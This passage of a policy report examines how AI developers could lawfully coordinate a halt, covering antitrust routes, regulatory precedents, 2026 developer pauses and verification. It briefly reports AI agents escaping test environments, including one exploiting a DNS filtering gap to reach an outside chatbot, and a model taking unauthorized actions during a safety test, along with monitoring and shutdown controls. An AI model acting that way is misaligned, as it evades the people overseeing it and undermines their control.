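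The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer. Independent experts drafted it in 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. Signatories set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to continue developing, selling or using a model. But each company chooses its own criteria, and one company's failure to meet them does not oblige others to stop. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines the code's eighth commitment, which makes a company's board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that its risk management is adequate. Internal auditors could provide that assurance, but they would still work for the company they were checking.

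European standards organizations are also writing standards to support the AI Act. One draft, prEN 18286, covers quality management, including documentation, traceability and corrective action. It was still out for comment and due for completion around the end of 2026, according to Hlido's *Standards · alignment in progress*. Corrective action can include withdrawing a faulty system from the market, but that does not stop a developer from building a more capable one.

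Guidelight AI Standards, an independent research organization, wants each developer to have a plan for containing a running model that is caught trying to escape human control, including when to cut off its access and when to shut it down. Guidelight found that most of the five leading American developers had not published a comprehensive plan, according to a summary by Cobo, a digital wallet company. Published plans would let rivals see in advance what each company treats as an emergency. But each plan would stop only one system at one company, and Guidelight cannot require developers to write one.

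*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes the most direct link between a standard and a halt. It combines a regular cycle of standard-setting with confidential reports to the government on how far each developer has automated its own research. If those measures failed to prevent a serious threat, the government could ask a court to halt a system's development, internal use or release. A judge could then do to a developer what the browser makers did to WoSign, and could also halt a model that the developer never meant to sell.

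## Agreements approved or brokered by governments

Rivals who want to hold back production together can first ask a public authority to approve their agreement, or a government can broker one itself. Approval reduces the legal risk and can make the agreement enforceable in court. In Europe, two industries sought approval for similar plans to withdraw their most polluting equipment, and only one received it.

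### Washing machines: approved

In October 1997 CECED, the trade association of European appliance makers, notified the European Commission that its members had agreed to stop making or importing washing machines graded D to G, with a few exceptions. European labels grade the machines from A, the most efficient, to G, and grades D to G were about a tenth of the market. The Commission approved the agreement in January 2000, although its published decision, *2000/475/EC* (2000), is dated January 1999.

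The Commission accepted that the agreement restricted competition, since buyers lost some choice and the cheapest machines might cost more. It applied the four conditions for an exemption under what is now Article 101. The agreement brought technical progress because it saved electricity. Buyers received a fair share of the benefit because lower electricity bills would repay the higher price within nine to 40 months, depending mainly on how often they did laundry. The Commission added that the cleaner air would have been a sufficient benefit even if individual buyers had gained nothing. It thought less restrictive measures, such as information campaigns, would achieve less. The companies could still compete on price, brand and performance.

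The approval ended with the agreement on December 31, 2001 (Agence Europe, *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines*, 2000). An outside firm handled the monitoring. A register of the EU's Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2004) names PricewaterhouseCoopers as the "entrusted notary" and lists four reports that CECED sent to the Commission between 2000 and 2003.

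The decision took 27 months. The companies could go ahead in the meantime, because EU law then protected them from fines once they had notified the Commission. AI developers could not use this procedure today, because since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for exemption. The Commission offers at most informal guidance on new questions.

CECED gave up such agreements for large appliances in 2007, complaining that weak official enforcement gave an advantage to competitors who did not comply. Approval had protected the members from antitrust law, but it did not make their rivals follow the standard.

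### Coal plants: refused

In September 2013 Dutch employers, unions, environmental groups and the government signed a national energy agreement. It included a deal among four electricity producers to close five coal plants from the 1980s, according to European Law Blog's *Sustainable Competition law* (2013). The producers' trade association asked the Dutch competition authority, ACM, whether the deal was legal. Within weeks ACM answered that it broke both Dutch and European cartel law.

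The five plants made up about 10% of Dutch generating capacity. ACM estimated that closing them early would raise wholesale electricity prices by an average of 0.9% between 2016 and 2021, costing users about €75 million a year. It valued the resulting cuts in emissions of sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles at about €30 million a year.

ACM gave no credit for the carbon dioxide the plants would stop emitting. The EU caps total carbon emissions from power stations and factories and lets companies trade permits under the cap. If the Dutch plants closed, other companies could buy the permits their owners no longer needed and emit the same amount.

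The finding drew a strong reaction. Don, who sat on ACM's board and was defending its decision, reports the two main criticisms in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*. Critics said that ACM should have judged the national agreement as a whole and that the benefits were much larger than it had calculated. The signatories accepted the ruling and looked for another way, according to a parliamentary paper published by Officiële Bekendmakingen. The government then set minimum efficiency standards that the old plants could not meet, and by mid-2017 regulation had closed all five, which the companies could not lawfully have agreed to do among themselves.

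The two authorities differed partly over whose benefits to count. The Commission included the gain to society as a whole, while ACM compared benefits and costs for Dutch electricity users. The facts also differed, since people who bought efficient washing machines recouped the extra cost, while electricity users would only have paid more.

A joint halt would share a problem with the carbon permits. If an outsider did the work that the members had stopped, an authority could reasonably give the halt little credit for reducing danger. The authority would also need to estimate that danger. Suppose a halt costs users $1 billion and a catastrophe would do $500 billion of damage, in line with Amodei's fear of a botnet. The halt is then worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.2 percentage points. That reduction is small, but nobody can yet show that a particular halt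 would achieve it.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, already allows the United States government to organize "voluntary agreements," in which competitors can cooperate with protection from antitrust suits.

The president, or an official with delegated power, must start the process by finding that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. The act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. After at least seven days' public notice, the official holds meetings with companies to draft an agreement. A government representative chairs the meetings, and the government keeps a full transcript.

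The sponsoring official must then certify in writing that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and must publish that finding. The agreement can take effect only after these steps, and it expires after five years unless officials renew it.

A company later accused of violating antitrust law can defend itself by proving that it was developing or carrying out the agreement and followed the rules. This defense applies in federal prosecutions, private lawsuits and cases under state antitrust law. It fails if the other side shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. The act also gives companies a defense if carrying out an agreement in an emergency makes them break a contract, which could help a developer that had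 promised its next model to a customer.

The COVID-19 pandemic tested how fast this process can work. President Trump delegated the power for medical supplies on March 27, 2020, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on May 21. An agreement with manufacturers and distributors took effect on August 17. It operated through separate plans of action, and the first, for masks and other protective equipment, wasn't ready until December. Four more followed in May 2021, covering tests, drugs, medical devices and medical gases. A process that takes more than eight months to produce its first plan would be too slow to start a halt after a dangerous model had appeared.

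The government could prepare the agreement in advance instead. Under a 1997 sealift agreement, shipping companies commit vessels that the military can call on in a war. A standing agreement among AI developers could similarly name a trigger and stay inactive until an adjudicator found that the trigger had occurred.

It is less clear that section 708 would cover a halt. The pandemic and sealift agreements helped companies deliver something the country needed, while AI developers would be agreeing to withhold something. The best argument that it would is that a model able to break into power grids threatens critical infrastructure, so delaying it serves national defense. A president who accepted this argument could go further than the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence without waiting for Congress, but the administration that refused Amodei's waiver seems unlikely to try.

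### Making outsiders pay: the tobacco settlement

Even if a government approved a halt, developers outside it could profit from it. The four largest American cigarette makers faced the same problem in November 1998, when they settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of treating smokers. They agreed to restrict their advertising and to pay the states about $206 billion over 25 years. The payments depended on how many cigarettes each company sold, so a company that had not signed could undercut those that had.

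The settlement therefore encouraged every state to pass a law requiring companies that had not joined either to do so or to put a fixed sum for each cigarette sold in the state into an escrow account at a bank. The sum was just under one cent in 1999 and rose to about 1.9 cents from 2007, or 38 cents a pack, before an adjustment for inflation. At that rate, a company selling 100 million packs a year had to set aside about $38 million.

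The outsider keeps the interest on the deposit and, unlike with a fine, gets the money back after 25 years unless the state wins or settles a claim against it. Until then, it cannot use the money to cut prices or expand, and the state knows the company will be able to pay for any harm it has done.

States also had a reason to enforce the escrow law. The companies that had signed could reduce their payments to the states if the settlement caused them to lose too much of the market to outsiders. They could not reduce payments to a state that had passed the law and enforced it diligently.

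Under each state's original law, an outsider could reclaim any part of its deposit that exceeded the state's share of the payments it would have made as a member. If a state was due 2% of the national settlement money, an outsider that sold only in that state could recover about 98% of its deposit. Outsiders concentrated their sales in a few states, and their share of the national market grew from less than 1% in 1997 to about 8% in 2003. Most states then closed the loophole.

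A similar law for AI could require a developer outside a halt to deposit money in proportion to its sales or its use of computing power. The developer would get the money back if it joined, or after some years if its models had caused no serious harm. This might reduce the number of customers and investors an outsider gained from the halt. The law would work poorly against a foreign company with no American sales, or one that gives its model away. A deposit based on sales would also miss a developer that used a new model only to build the next one.

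The settlement also supports the suspicion that companies can use a public purpose to hide private gain. The largest companies raised the wholesale price by 45 cents a pack almost as soon as they signed. A cigarette wholesaler sued, arguing that the settlement had created a cartel. In *A.D. Bedell v. Philip Morris* (2001), a federal appeals court thought the complaint plausibly described a cartel, but dismissed the suit because the law protects companies that negotiate a settlement with governments.

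### Letters and guidelines from the antitrust agencies

AI developers already have several routes to antitrust clearance, which Miller says give different degrees of protection. The simplest is to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. Companies describe what they plan to do, and the Department says whether it currently intends to sue. It can change its mind, but according to its rules, it has never brought a criminal case after a company fully disclosed its plans. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.

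A letter does not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. It may also arrive too late, because reviews often take months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Reviews can be much quicker in an emergency. In March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer pandemic requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and by April 4 the Justice Department had cleared five distributors of medical supplies to work together. Those companies had promised not to use the arrangement to raise prices or reduce output, but developers asking to halt could not make the promise about output.

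The agencies have not rejected the idea outright. A senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A detailed request would give them a specific proposal to assess.

The agencies could also publish general guidelines. Their previous ones, from 2000, described "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024 as outdated. Felstead points out that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, which might make him open to a replacement. But in September 2026 Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push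 For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

The agencies asked the public for comments on new guidelines, and RAND and several other research groups urged them to cover AI security. The revision was still in progress in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the new guidelines should contain. In mid-November the experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety, so the inquiry had apparently not yet produced the guidance developers needed.

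Guidelines could reassure cautious lawyers about research and testing, but they would be a weak basis for a halt because they do not bind courts and the agencies can withdraw them at any time. Experience with cybersecurity suggests that companies would want more protection. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about computer attacks, but companies remained uncertain enough that Congress passed an exemption 20 months later.

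### What Congress has passed, and what it might pass

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already covers some of what developers would do during a halt. It would shield a joint venture to study alignment from treble damages, even under state law, as long as the venture kept to the activities described in its notice to the federal antitrust agencies. Developers could therefore work together to meet the release condition, but the act would not cover the halt itself, because it excludes agreements to limit output. According to Just Security, researchers who need to share an urgent finding also rarely have time to set up a formal venture.

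A bill that Senators Schiff and Banks introduced on July 23, five days before the employees' letter, would also cover the halt. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt agreements whose exclusive purpose is to reduce certain AI security risks by delaying or limiting work, including training, internal use and release. The listed risks include weapons, loss of human control, theft by hostile countries, and autonomous improvement that creates a substantial risk of one of these.

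Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before the delay began, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its permission. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the delay was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

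Just Security gives an example of how companies might use the exemption. An executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before release. If several developers wanted to allow 90 days, each might fear losing customers to the others. Under the exemption, they could agree to wait together. The article is a useful guide to the bill, but it isn't neutral, because its authors' organization advised the sponsors.

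The bill became more favorable to companies as it developed. Latta (2026) offered an earlier version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, in the House in June. It required notice to both the Justice Department and the FTC, and companies would have lost their protection if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. In the July bill, the FTC has no role and the Attorney General must persuade a court. The earlier version protected only exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating a delay, while the July bill expressly protects agreements.

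A halt proposed for safety could still fail the requirement of an exclusive purpose. Suppose the leading developer sincerely proposes a halt for safety, but the halt would also preserve its lead. A plaintiff would argue that preserving the lead was a substantial part of the purpose, and the developer might have to go through most of a trial to prove otherwise. If it failed to prove this, it would still face treble damages, which the bill leaves in place.

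The bill's prospects were uncertain. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists sponsors from both parties and includes Google among the supporters. On July 13, the senators also submitted a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Congressional Record, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. In October, however, the administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging," an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

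A state could also supervise a halt. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California program that limited the supply of raisins to raise their price, because federal antitrust law does not forbid restraints that a state imposes. Later decisions extend this protection to private companies if the state has a clear policy of displacing competition and its officials actively supervise the companies' conduct. The state legislators who called for a pacing framework in September could therefore offer companies antitrust protection as well as encouragement. But California would struggle to supervise work in Texas, and it would need officials able to judge the companies' decisions.

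| Route | What it protects | Against whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The conduct the companies described | In practice, the Justice Department only | Until the Department changes its mind |
| New agency guidelines | Whatever kinds of collaboration they describe | Nobody with certainty; they indicate when the federal agencies would sue | Until the agencies withdraw them |
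| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, but not limits on output | Private and state plaintiffs, who can recover only their actual loss | While the venture keeps to its notice |
| Section 708 | Actions under an approved agreement | Federal, state and private antitrust plaintiffs | Five years, renewable |
| Schiff and Banks bill, if passed | Sharing information, and joint delays after notice | Federal, state and private antitrust plaintiffs, if the companies prove their purpose | No expiry date |
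| State supervision | Restraints that follow a clear state policy | Federal and private plaintiffs under federal antitrust law | While the state actively supervises |

None of these routes would exempt a halt from Article 101 in Europe.

### Clearance as a cover for collusion

Most of the experts who answered the Chamber opposed a statutory exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications." Another feared that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, and preferred guidance because agencies can correct it more easily. One suggested that the agencies answer requests for business review letters promptly. Another thought such a letter would suit the issue but lacked confidence in today's agencies.

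The steel producers who packed a vote against plastic conduit show that this fear is reasonable. AI developers could agree on a halt when their next models were late anyway, or use safety meetings to discuss prices. An exemption that required only a sincere-sounding explanation would make both easier.

Several safeguards made these agreements harder to abuse. The washing machine makers had an outside notary and kept competing on price. Their exemption ended on a fixed date, so it could not continue indefinitely after the reason for it had gone. Section 708 requires officials to attend meetings and the Attorney General to consider less harmful alternatives. The Dutch authority estimated what customers would lose, and the loss was large enough to stop the deal. Each safeguard has a drawback, usually delay or reduced secrecy, and a company that does not trust the government may dislike having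 officials at its meetings.

The Schiff and Banks bill has fewer of these protections. It puts the burden of proof on the companies and requires internal controls on information they receive from rivals. But it has no expiry date, whereas Congress wrote the 2015 cybersecurity exemption to end after ten years. The companies' notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so a subscriber might not know that a halt existed. The bill expressly does not permit price-fixing or boycotts, but that clause applies only to information sharing. For agreements to delay, the main protection is the requirement of an exclusive purpose.

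Congress could fix much of this and still let developers halt as soon as they gave notice. The exemption could end after 60 days unless the Attorney General had published a finding that no milder restriction would be enough. Each renewal could last six months, require an outside auditor to collect sensitive data, and bar companies from discussing prices. The Attorney General would have good reason to doubt the motives of a developer that wanted clearance for a halt but objected to an auditor or an end date.

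## What AI developers have done, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026 the leading AI developers had not agreed on a joint halt or obtained antitrust clearance for one. Some had independently stopped part of their work. How long they stopped and what they lost by stopping are better evidence of how they would behave under an agreement than their executives' promises.

### The 2023 letter

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an appeal for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked that the pause include every key developer and be verifiable, and that governments impose one if the companies did not act quickly.

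No company paused. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticized the letter and did not present this as agreement with it. In May Google announced that it was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, set up xAI in March and launched it in July.

The letter provided for no inspectors or penalties, so its failure is weak evidence of how companies would treat an enforced agreement. A company that is not about to train a new model gives up nothing by observing a pause on training. Altman's remark points to this problem, which came up again in 2026.

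### Clauses that depend on a rival

Over the next two years, the leading developers published safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. OpenAI will not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with a "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

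The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that once one company has released a model that can help build a biological weapon, a second company's caution prevents little further harm, because a criminal can use the first model. This is sensible for releases but works less well for internal development, where every company training a misaligned model adds a separate chance of losing control. Such a clause also makes the strength of OpenAI's promise depend partly on its least careful rival.

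Anthropic's early policies contained a similar exception. Versions before February 2026 also committed the company to stop training if its safeguards were not ready. In Version 3, adopted that month, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises a delay only if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Google DeepMind is vaguer in its 2025 framework, warning that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

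By the start of summer 2026, all three companies therefore had some way to do less on safety if their rivals did less. OpenAI's clause may not last. The company announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

If a developer relaxes its safety framework, the change should at least be public, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to explain any material change within 30 days. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with this law and the EU's. It mainly covers models that OpenAI has already released and applies to internal use only in some cases, so it would do little to stop OpenAI from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

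### OpenAI's August pause

The Hugging Face break-in tested the frameworks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then let jobs resume one at a time under stricter controls. On August 7 it decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

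For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on the models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run and many jobs involving Astra on hold for longer. It used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. Staff are now expected to pause any activity that sets off a serious alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

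OpenAI said the pause was expensive, but the only figure it gave was for monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers will not pay for the monitoring. Outside groups reviewed the break-in, but no independent party confirmed that training had stopped.

Around the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Until then, OpenAI had appeared to be slowing down alone. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos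 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, adds that Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

The two companies had therefore paused similar work within weeks of each other, apparently without coordinating. The public learned of Anthropic's pause only when the company chose to announce it. Until then, a rival waiting for Anthropic to stop would presumably not have known that it had.

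OpenAI did not hold back Astra itself for long. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical, the first it had rated so highly. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it the same week, with extra safeguards. The framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI set that standard and decided for itself that it had met it.

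### The September call and OpenAI's second pause

On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage meant it would give up less by delaying a training run, so it is hard to know how much of its interest in slowing down came from concern about safety.

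Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared the next day, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis quickly endorsed it. Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind the month before, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), so his support did not necessarily commit the company. OpenAI kept Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators, announcing on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups were starting work.

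OpenAI had been less willing to accept evaluators it could not choose. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, one of the state legislators who called for a pacing framework, criticized the company for trying to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits, including one in Massachusetts.

OpenAI paused training again on September 20, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. An AI agent with an information-retrieval task had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones but still suspended training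 and evaluation of its newest models, and any use of them with tools.

This pause was broader than the one in August, but it did not affect ChatGPT or the models OpenAI sells to other companies. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened and planned to start a new one. It would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). During the pause, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorized behavior.

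OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause. It again decided for itself when to resume, and no rival announced a matching pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. For now, OpenAI treats a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation, as an aspiration. A shared standard for such documents could become a release condition if someone other than the developer judged them.

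### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, while OpenAI's training was still suspended, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

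The Accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

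A board committee could stop a training run after a bad report, but the Accord does not define a result that would require it to. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

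The Accord's main achievement was its membership, which included xAI, absent from the July employee letter, and Meta, whose chief executive had mocked rivals for talking about doom. Signing required little new from Anthropic and OpenAI, since both had already promised to admit outside evaluators. The public cannot easily check whether any signer complies, because the auditors report to each company's own board.

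An earlier agreement with the White House on voluntary 30-day reviews of new models before release is even harder to check. The leading companies accepted it in August, but Nolan reports that the administration did not publish the text and that people familiar with it said open-weight models appeared to be exempt. The agreement reportedly also restricts the developer's own staff from using the model during the review. That would be a short halt on internal use, but outsiders do not know which models it covers.

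The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate." The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the agreement set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could help start a joint halt, because a developer has to know about a rival's accident before it can respond. However, the Paris Call does not require signers to stop when they receive an alert.

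### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic postponed its next training run from November to January. Unlike the earlier pauses, this one was not prompted by an accident, as Amodei stresses in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic's pause in general releases, meant to last until it has better filters against misuse, also delayed some launches. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

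Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would be risking half its lead. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says he thinks the true figure is slightly higher but still small, because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

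These estimates measure different things. Releasing a model late can lose Anthropic customers even if its research has hardly slowed, so the delay could be expensive for the company and still give the world very little extra time. Lifland expects Anthropic's experimental 14-day waiting period to help more, if the company keeps to it as AI takes over more of the research.

The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seems. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. Investors could also sue over a materially false statement, now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. These are reasons to believe the run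 is late, but the date it would otherwise have started is still unknown. Anthropic's embedded evaluators might be able to find it in internal plans.

OpenAI did not match the delay. On the same day, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. The essay proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but it also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin reports that, a day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

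### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The industry already has a body that might coordinate a joint halt. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and managing risk and helps pay for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

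That agreement resembles the notification step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but without the joint pause that follows it. The Forum cannot order a member to halt. It has no inspectors like INPO's, and it offers nothing its members need badly enough to fear losing. Its founders could give it more power by contract, but that would raise the same antitrust problems as any other pact. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate Standards Authority, which suggests they do not expect the Forum to do this work.

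### Spreading by example, or stopping alone

| Step | Did rivals match it? | Could outsiders check it? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents | Outside reviewers studied the break-in, not the pause | Two weeks of some training, a larger run on hold, and more monitoring |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | No known independent check | 11 days and an abandoned training run |
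| White House Accord | Six companies signed together | Only through auditors who report to the board | Little for companies that already had evaluators |
| Paris Call | Ten companies signed, but not Google or Meta | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Very little |
| Anthropic's November delay | No | Possibly by its embedded evaluators | At least six weeks, with launches delayed and staff moved |

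Amodei believes that restraint can spread through what he calls a race to the top. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He finds that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Employees also have some influence. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause.

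Embedded evaluators are the clearest example of a practice spreading among developers in 2026. Anthropic committed to them in September, the Accord recommended outside evaluators for the whole industry less than three weeks later, and OpenAI had its own by mid-November. The pauses also changed over the year. After the summer, Roon, an AI commentator whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote that next time the companies should slow down before losing control of anything. Anthropic's delay in November came before any such loss of control.

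Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The practices that spread also required fairly little sacrifice. An evaluator, for example, slows a company down only if someone acts on the findings. No company copied a rival's halt to its most advanced work. Even the two summer pauses are doubtful examples of imitation, since Anthropic's followed its own incidents and each company might have paused regardless of the other.

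Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." The year's other pauses were also ad hoc. Every halt was short and unilateral. The company kept selling its existing models throughout and could have ended the halt at any time. This is good evidence that developers will accept delays of a few weeks for safety, especially after an accident, but it gives almost no indication of whether they would accept a six-month halt.

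Anthropic and OpenAI's short pauses do not prove that they would refuse a longer one. A company that prefers to stop only if its rivals do would also pause briefly alone and ask for a common rule, which is roughly what both companies did. They also had a legal reason to avoid coordinating, particularly after subscribers sued them in September for allegedly agreeing to slow down. A cautious lawyer would have advised them to pause separately whether or not they wanted to do more.

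In his September essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. A joint halt would require companies to do so. In 2026, no developer announced that it was halting work because of an accident at a rival.

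## Verification: can others tell that a developer has stopped?

Rivals in a joint halt would need to find out for themselves whether a developer had stopped, and soon enough that it would not gain by cheating. They could not wait for an announcement, as the public did with Anthropic's summer pause. How much they could find out depends on what the agreement covers, which might include large training runs, smaller experiments, internal use of a model for research, and work that a developer has moved to another site or company.

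### What shows from outside

Large training runs are the easiest to detect. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A run on 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. The chips work in step, so their demand for power rises and falls together. Meta's engineers reported in 2024 that this could make a data center's power use swing by tens of megawatts, which an electricity company would notice.

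Satellites can find large data centers, and the research group Epoch AI already uses satellite photographs and permits to estimate their capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests infrared images, inspections of suspect sites, and checks for hidden rooms full of chips in data centers. Tamper-evident cameras, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses, could monitor the chips between inspections.

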